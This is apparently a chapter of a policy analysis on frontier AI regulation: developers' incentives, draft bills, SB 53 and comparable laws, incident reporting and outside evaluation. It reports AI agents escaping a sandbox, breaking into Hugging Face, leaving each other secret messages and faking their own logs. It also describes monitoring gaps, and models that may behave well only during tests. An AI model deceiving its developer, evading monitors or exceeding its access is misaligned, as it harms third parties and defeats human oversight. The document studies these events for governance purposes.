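Employees' opinions matter too, because good researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that rivals then almost always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see. It would work less well for safeguards that a company can quietly weaken after the candidate has signed.

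Developers also share a reputation. A serious accident at one company could bring lawsuits, lost customers and hasty laws for all of them, so a careful developer has a selfish reason to care what its rivals do.

### Would a developer want its rivals regulated?

AI developers can have reason to want regulation for their rivals, as a simple game shows. Two equally strong developers each choose whether to delay a model for more safety work or rush it out. The numbers are made-up scores for how well each developer does, with the first developer's score listed first.

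| | Second company delays | Second company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company delays | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| First company rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. A company that rushes gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival delays, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. So both rush and get 3, though each would get 6 if both delayed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described the same predicament, writing that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

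A law that makes both companies delay raises each one's score from 3 to 6. A company does even better under a law that binds only its rival, because it can then rush and score 8. It does worst under a law that binds it alone, which leaves it with 1. A developer in this position strongly wants its rival regulated and will accept being regulated itself to get that.

Companies that face each other repeatedly might cooperate without a law. Suppose each agrees to delay as long as the other does, and to rush in every later round if the other cheats. A company that cheats gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, while a company gets 6 each round if both keep delaying. Cheating gains a company nothing if it values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before. But each company must be able to see whether the other is delaying. Each must also expect later rounds, which a developer may not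 do if it thinks its next model could build its own successors and leave everyone else behind. An agreement between competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law.

In the game, a company that expects to win the race has less to gain from a rule and might oppose it. If it expects 7 points instead of 3 when both companies rush, a rule binding both would leave it one point worse off. It would still prefer a rule that bound only its rival, but raising its payoff from 7 to 8 may not justify a fight in Congress.

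A company may also fear that a rule written for everybody will in practice bind only itself, because officials dislike it or because its main rival is abroad. If it puts the chance of this above 60 percent, it does better with no rule at all. (At 60 percent, it expects four-tenths of 6 plus six-tenths of 1, which is 3.)

The precedent also matters, because a new agency may start with a rule that the company likes and later impose others that it doesn't. The company will oppose a rule binding both companies if it expects to lose more than 3 points from those later rules, and even a rule binding only its rival if it expects to lose more than 5.

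So the claim that developers do not want their rivals regulated would hold only for some companies, such as one that is confident of its lead or one that fears the government more than its competitors.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

The game treats the companies as equals. In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman studied companies that are not equal and described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive if the rule hurts its rivals more, because it can then raise prices or take their customers. A $50 million yearly audit, for example, would take a quarter of one percent of sales from a developer that sells $20 billion a year, but all the sales of a start-up that sells $50 million.

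Sacks has argued against Amodei's plans, describing the proposed duties as fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but companies making many small, customised models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

History offers some support, though the evidence is ambiguous. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against the campaign for AI regulation, says that Chicago's large meatpackers supported federal inspection around 1900. They wanted the Treasury to pay the inspectors, and it did, while their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. But the packers also wanted inspection because it reopened European markets that had shut out American meat. A packer could therefore want the law both because it could burden small firms and because it could reassure customers.

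Under the two theories, companies would want somewhat different laws. A company trying to escape a race wants strict duties for its closest rivals and has little reason to care about start-ups, while one trying to raise rivals' costs wants a broad law with high fixed costs. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's plan of November 2026 would bind only frontier companies. That counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge.

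Exempting small companies doesn't fully answer the charge that regulation protects incumbents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that if the rules bind only companies with armies of lawyers, the incumbents will write them and shut the door behind them. A newcomer that grows large enough to compete at the frontier would face rules that its older rivals helped to shape. The exemption also carries a safety risk, since a small model that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too.

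### The calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, the heads of competing companies asked for something close to a rule binding them all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposed starting with embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, followed by common limits for companies in democratic countries and then an international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considered embedded assessment essential for checking whether developers keep any promise to slow down, so it would provide the verification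 that the repeated game requires.

Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that rivals responded quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. These statements did not bind the companies to a particular pace.

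WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump, unconvinced, asked on 14 September when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. The game suggests that a rule slowing every developer equally need not bankrupt any of them, and may leave them all better off than an unrestricted race.

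On 30 November the companies asked for regulation again, in more detail. Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wanted a law because one company's failure to comply could endanger the public. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could outgrow human understanding, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

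AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight AI companies would accept, even after their leaders signed voluntary commitments in September. Companies risk little by publicly calling for regulation while no bill is close to passing.

### "Go ahead"

Sacks responded to the September calls the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic account from a conservative outlet, reproduces his post. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI think their models are too dangerous, they should slow down, and that they need nobody's permission because they lead the field. He argued that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail and suggest another attempt at regulatory capture.

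This is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Anthropic has partly taken it. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on future ones, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

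Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In the game, Anthropic would be the company that scores 1 while its rival scores 8. Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic lost by waiting. Six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk.

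Sacks's argument is strongest if Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as he believes, because two companies with a secure lead could slow down together and lose little. The argument is weaker if Google, xAI or a Chinese developer would catch up, because then neither company could improve safety much by waiting. Google's autumn releases suggest that at least one competitor is close.

Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in Musk's SpaceX and in many AI start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. When he was the president's AI adviser, ethics rules required the firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. An investor in start-ups can sincerely believe that regulation hurts them, and the head of a leading laboratory can sincerely believe that a race is dangerous. Their financial interests don't show that either argument is wrong.

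The same article describes some company leaders working against the public calls. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly stalled one plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to Trump about it. Yet Musk had praised Hassabis for proposing a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The plans may have differed in ways that mattered to him, or he may support a regulator only in principle.

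### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Critics could then compare the company's public statements with the draft it had been circulating privately.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only when the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and grave enough to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to issue a stop order, and no other federal agency could act on its own.

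*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes objections to the bill. Before blocking a model, a court would have to consider the harm that doing so would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

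Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Bullock also defended part of it. He suggested, in remarks that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that someone who cares about safety might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Commerce Department had blocked Mythos and Fable in June, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. A company with that experience may well think it likely that a rule would bind it alone.

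Distrust of the president explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but it does not explain the rules on evaluators, because letting evaluators certify themselves protects nobody from a vindictive official. Those rules were also weaker than what Amodei had publicly requested a few months earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for testing by a government agency, or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The critics have the stronger argument on this point.

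Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of existing proposals that left out some of what the company wanted. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that some members of Congress will not support a bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. He promised changes to the provisions that would override state laws. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), reports that he also promised proposals to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. Sacks, by contrast, criticized the draft as potentially too broad, warning that its definition of a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley.

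By the end of November, Amodei had taken a stricter public position. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. The change may have been a response to criticism, or the draft may have been an initial negotiating position, and a new bill would be better evidence than another essay.

### State laws and elections

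Anthropic supported state laws before it made its federal plans. In 2025 it backed California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and that OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

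SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic, which already published much of the required information. The law put more pressure on companies that disclosed less. This fits both the game and the theory of raising rivals' costs, if the rivals are other large developers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that thresholds would protect start-ups. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises a 2025 newspaper article in which Amodei gave a further reason. He argued that companies that disclose their safety work voluntarily may lose the incentive to do so as their models become more powerful, so the law should require them to continue.

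The leaked draft would have overridden all three state laws. This is consistent with Clark's explanation in 2025 that Anthropic supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that it would prefer a single national standard. Hashim's comparison suggests, however, that the national standard in the draft was not strong enough to justify giving up the state ones.

Not all resistance to state laws comes from developers. In February 2026 the White House tried to stop a Utah bill that mostly followed SB 53, even though AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. In Colorado, the opinion piece *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) blames more than 150 industry lobbyists for stripping the duty of care from the state's law on discrimination by algorithms. MacCleery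 writes about the industry as a whole, so her account is weak evidence about any single frontier developer. It does suggest that businesses fight hardest against laws that would change what they owe to the people they harm.

Companies also spend money on elections. Transformer reports that in early 2026 Meta launched two state-level super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums to influence elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. A company worried about state laws has reason to spend on state elections. But election spending shows only roughly what a company wants, because a group can back a candidate for many reasons and need not mention AI in its advertisements. The candidates' later votes on AI bills are better evidence than the size of the budget.

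### What conduct can reveal about motive

A company's motive is hard to infer from its support for regulation, because concern for the public and concern for profit often lead to the same position. In the game, a company that cares only about its own score and one that cares only about preventing a disaster both want a law that slows everyone down.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote both essays. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers of the first essay ranged from those who thought it was marketing for the sale to those who thought it was far too timid. A warning that a company's product may become uncontrollable could attract investors by making the product seem powerful, or it could frighten them away. Nobody can infer Amodei's motive from the timing without knowing which effect he expected.

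People within a company also want different things. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Executives, lobbyists and investors may disagree with them and with each other. An essay by a chief executive and a draft from the policy team can therefore conflict without anyone lying.

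Better evidence would come from a case where safety and profit clearly conflict, such as a company supporting a rule that costs it more than its rivals. Anthropic's mixed record includes something close to this. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company circulated a draft that would have made such restrictions harder to impose. Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to give regulators the power to block a model even before it is trained.

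## Getting information out of developers

Developers know things about their models that nobody else can observe. A disclosure rule sets out what a developer must report, to whom, how soon, and the penalty for withholding information or lying. A mistake in any of these can make the others ineffective. A report that arrives within a day is of little use to an office that can't understand it, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a company to disclose a fact that would cost it $50 million in sales.

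### Who needs to know what

Suppose a tester finds that a certain style of question gets an unreleased model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The public has a good claim to know that the model failed a biology test and whether the company released it anyway. Other developers need to know the style of question so they can try it on their own models. Only a few government specialists need the model's answers, which other people could use as instructions for growing the virus.

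Tiered disclosure means giving each group the information it can use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scheme. Developers would tell only governments about their training methods and upcoming training runs. They would share test results, accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. Kolt did the research at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors worked, and the scheme protects the secrets a developer would most want to keep. But the public also has a reason to want them protected, since a leaked training method could help every rival build stronger models sooner.

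Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a capability. A company that wants to keep such a technique from its rivals will call it a capability, so someone outside the company has to be able to dispute that classification.

They want any government office that receives such reports to have expertise, a mandate, independence and the ability to keep the reports secret. Since few offices could meet all these conditions for every subject, they suggest dividing the reports by subject, so that a cybersecurity agency gets reports on hacking and a biosecurity agency gets reports on viruses.

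### Reports in exchange for reports

Kolt and colleagues also proposed a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute reports receive other developers' reports. A company would then have to contribute its own reports to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

Reciprocal sharing appeals least to the developer with the most important failures to report. If five developers each learn of ten failures a year, a company that joins gives ten reports and gets forty. But suppose the leading developer has thirty failures, because its models do things that others cannot do yet, and the other four have five each. The leader then gives thirty reports and gets twenty, many of them about problems it has already solved. Members could also meet their obligations by reporting trivial failures, so someone would have to set a minimum standard for reports.

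The exchange makes more sense alongside a legal duty to report than in place of one. The law could compel reports of the worst incidents, and reciprocity could reward companies for sharing the rest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Any rival running a similar service would have wanted to know about the flaw at once. California and New York laws let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, but neither provides for passing them to other developers.

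### Three sets of rules

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines that as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses the commitments in its framework but is legally required to keep them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

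*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they have the expertise, and in return it should give government the evidence to write better rules later.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. The European Union's Code of Practice spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

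| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions, and "in detail" | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
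| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who manage serious risks | No section of its own | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

The two American laws and the Code handle secrets in opposite ways. Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office gets the full document, but the public may get very little. It would be better to give the regulator the full text and the public a redacted copy, since an official who sees only the redacted copy can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or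 a failed test.

### Clocks and fines

The Code sets a different deadline for each kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. Reporting in stages eases the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. California allows companies to amend their first report but doesn't require them to.

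The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as its length. In California the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still investigating can argue that it has not discovered one yet. New York closes most of this gap by also starting the period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The American fines are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, $1 million is 0.005 percent of revenue, and if the state catches one concealed incident in ten, a $1 million fine averages $100,000 per concealed incident. New York's legislature first set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California applies the same maximum to a missing report, a broken promise and a materially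 false statement, but exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI wants stronger federal rules, but its objection is supported by the statute, which requires no audits or inspections.

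### California's first test

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and causing death or injury as a result; a catastrophic risk coming true; a loss of control that kills or injures someone; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face case and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the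 clause on deception could apply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that this clause can determine whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

The law excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's reading that it excluded the episode because it began in a safety test. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The case for a report was therefore stronger than the state's answer suggests, though someone would still have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it finds no such increase, the state may never learn that the question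 arose.

Little else is known about the law's first year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and does not require an anonymised summary until January 2027, so until then it gives the public no right to know even how many reports the state has received. New York's first summary is due a year later.

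The failure led to pressure to repair the law. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes a request for closer monitoring of models during training and testing, and for tighter security, neither of which is a duty to report more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered experts to recommend a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts' November recommendations included wider incident reporting, but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

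### Near misses and small incidents

Aviation's penalty-free reporting also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. According to *AI incident reporting*, a review of practice in several industries, pilots and others can report a near miss in confidence to NASA, a neutral third party. Frontier developers have no comparable duty or channel in California or the EU.

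*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the two regimes and found that both wait for confirmed harm in most cases. This is a poor fit for some of the worst risks, because by the time anyone confirms the harm, it is too late to prevent it. A developer may also see its model help a user with a biological weapon and never learn what the user did next, because the harm happens outside its systems.

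Neither regime combines related incidents that are too small to report individually. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the sexualised deepfakes that people made with xAI's chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, but together they rank as severe. A rule already requires European banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause. The EU would find this hard to do for AI even with such a rule. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports go to different national and European bodies, and nobody has a mandate to pool or publish them.

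The researchers then tested ten incidents against eight criteria they wrote themselves, which do allow for near misses and clusters. Five incidents triggered the highest level of response, two triggered an alert, and three triggered nothing, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the researchers wrote the criteria, the exercise is better evidence about which kinds of rule catch which kinds of event than about how SB 53 or the AI Act performs.

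A duty to report every near miss could produce more reports than an office can read. UK AISI counted nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs, and a large developer runs far more tests. Gomez and colleagues suggest a short list of events that developers must always report, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. The list would include help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and the developer's loss of control. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Developers could report less serious events as a periodic count.

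Some harms are ongoing, with no clear beginning or end to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm triggered by the existence of such users would never stop. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which track their normal losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first need to agree on what to count.

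### What companies publish unprompted

OpenAI has published a good deal without any law requiring it. The company had released 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Any June case first published in October was at least three and a half months old.

Outsiders sometimes learned of these incidents late or from a source other than the developer. Information Age reported that Australia's government heard only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters, rather than OpenAI, revealed it in September.

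A company can have decent reasons to delay publishing details of a security incident. It needs time to find out what happened, and describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. These reasons justify making the public wait, but not the victim or a regulator, since a victim can change its passwords and a regulator can warn others.

A company's silence is harder to interpret than a late report. When KQED looked in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its models. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents, failed to notice them or chose not to mention them, and such a company gets better press than one that has published 19 cases. In September ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully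 open about loss of control over unreleased models. These organisations are campaigning for binding rules, but the German case supports their complaint. The public has learned far more from voluntary disclosure than from SB 53 so far, but nobody can use voluntary disclosure to compare companies.

### Employees as a channel

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they know what their company left out. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, they may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates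 to the person who made the complaint on what they have done about it.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. That standard is hard to meet, so it should make companies hesitate to retaliate.

However, the protection covers a narrow group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments restricted who qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computers and finds evidence of an escape would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. If the escape falls below SB 53's reporting threshold, the company broke no law by keeping quiet about it. A narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens the employee's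 protection as well as the company's duty to report.

The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC reports that the company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to admitting them.

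Both sides could be describing the same events. If an employee gives an evaluator a document that company policy restricts, dismissing that employee punishes both mishandling information and talking to an evaluator. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, whether the evaluator was already bound to secrecy, and whether OpenAI dismisses people for similar breaches when the information wouldn't hurt its reputation. A company needs to be able to punish leaks, since some would help attackers or competitors.

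Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may share will share less than they are allowed to, and embedded assessment relies on staff answering questions freely. SB 53's special protection helps little here because its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. An employee can safely take a concern about a model's behaviour to the attorney general's office, which may not understand it, but not to a group like METR, which would understand it. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list, on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential. Even without a new law, companies could tell staff in writing what they may share with which evaluator.

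### Signs that disclosure is failing

Delay is the easiest sign to check. For each incident, an overseer can record when it happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the victim, the government and the public each learned of it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. One such case may be bad luck, but if victims and journalists repeatedly identify incidents before the company reports them, its monitoring or its reporting is weak.

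Selection is harder to see, but a method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of it. Suppose a company has published 20 incidents, and outsiders then independently find 5, 2 of which the company had already published. If the company published the same share of all incidents, 40 percent, there were about 50 in total. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders tend to find conspicuous incidents, which a company is also more likely to publish.

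A law like SB 53, which fines a company for breaking its own framework, gives companies a reason to write vaguely. To spot vague commitments, a reader can ask what the company would have to do to violate each one. Almost nothing would violate a promise to "take appropriate measures." An example of a commitment that is easy to check is a promise to withhold a model that passes a named biology test. New York's requirement to describe practices in detail should reduce the vagueness a little. It also helps to keep old versions of a framework, because SB 53 lets a company change it if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute review which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

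A large redaction can be legitimate. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a study of its research, saying that publication could speed up other developers. Outsiders can assess that reason, and METR had seen the evidence and could describe how much was missing. A redaction deserves more suspicion when the company gives no reason for it or when nobody outside the company has read the redacted material.

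## How much access outside evaluators need

To check whether a developer's disclosures are true, outsiders usually need more access than the public has. How much more depends on the claim. An evaluator can ask a model how to grow a virus and see whether it explains. But the evaluator has to examine a developer's systems for monitoring its own AI agents to find out whether the developer would notice those agents breaking into another company.

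### Four levels of access

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its answers. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it won't is much harder. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one task in 1,000. The rule of thumb for this limit is to divide three by the number of tests. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could still misbehave thousands of times a day, and this estimate assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks.

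Evaluators have also tended to get only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while its developer is using the model internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind most of the July hacking as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

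Evaluators can learn more about a model if they can read its unedited reasoning, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or compare versions saved at different points in training. Apollo Research (2026) wants this access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Earlier versions are useful because a finished model may show no trace of behaviour that was visible halfway through training, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation GovAI. But a model's internals don't show which company systems it can reach, or whether anybody is watching it.

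Incident logs, transcripts of agents' work and other company records can help answer those questions. In May 2026 METR published a Frontier Risk Report based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

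But records are the company's own account, and even an accurate figure can mislead an evaluator who checks nothing else. For example, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal traffic went unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues point out, however, that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

An embedded evaluator can compare a company's records with its live systems and with what its staff say. She can test the monitoring system, ask the engineer who built it why it failed if it does, and then test the repair. METR called one flaw that it found this way "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But an embedded evaluator can't prove that the company has hidden nothing, because employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and the company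 decides which systems she can access.

### Four levels of assurance

Access is only one factor in how much to trust an audit. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
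| AAL-2 | Broader conclusions about the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the company's systems and processes that take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor about something important | Not yet feasible |

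The embedded assessments of 2026 moved practice towards AAL-2, at least for the few subjects they covered. AAL-4 is still a long way off. An auditor who receives every document she asks for can't be sure she asked for the right ones, so she would need a way to detect systems or records that nobody had mentioned. Brundage and colleagues want companies and funders to pay for research on this problem and run early trials.

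### Anthropic: one evaluator, three weeks

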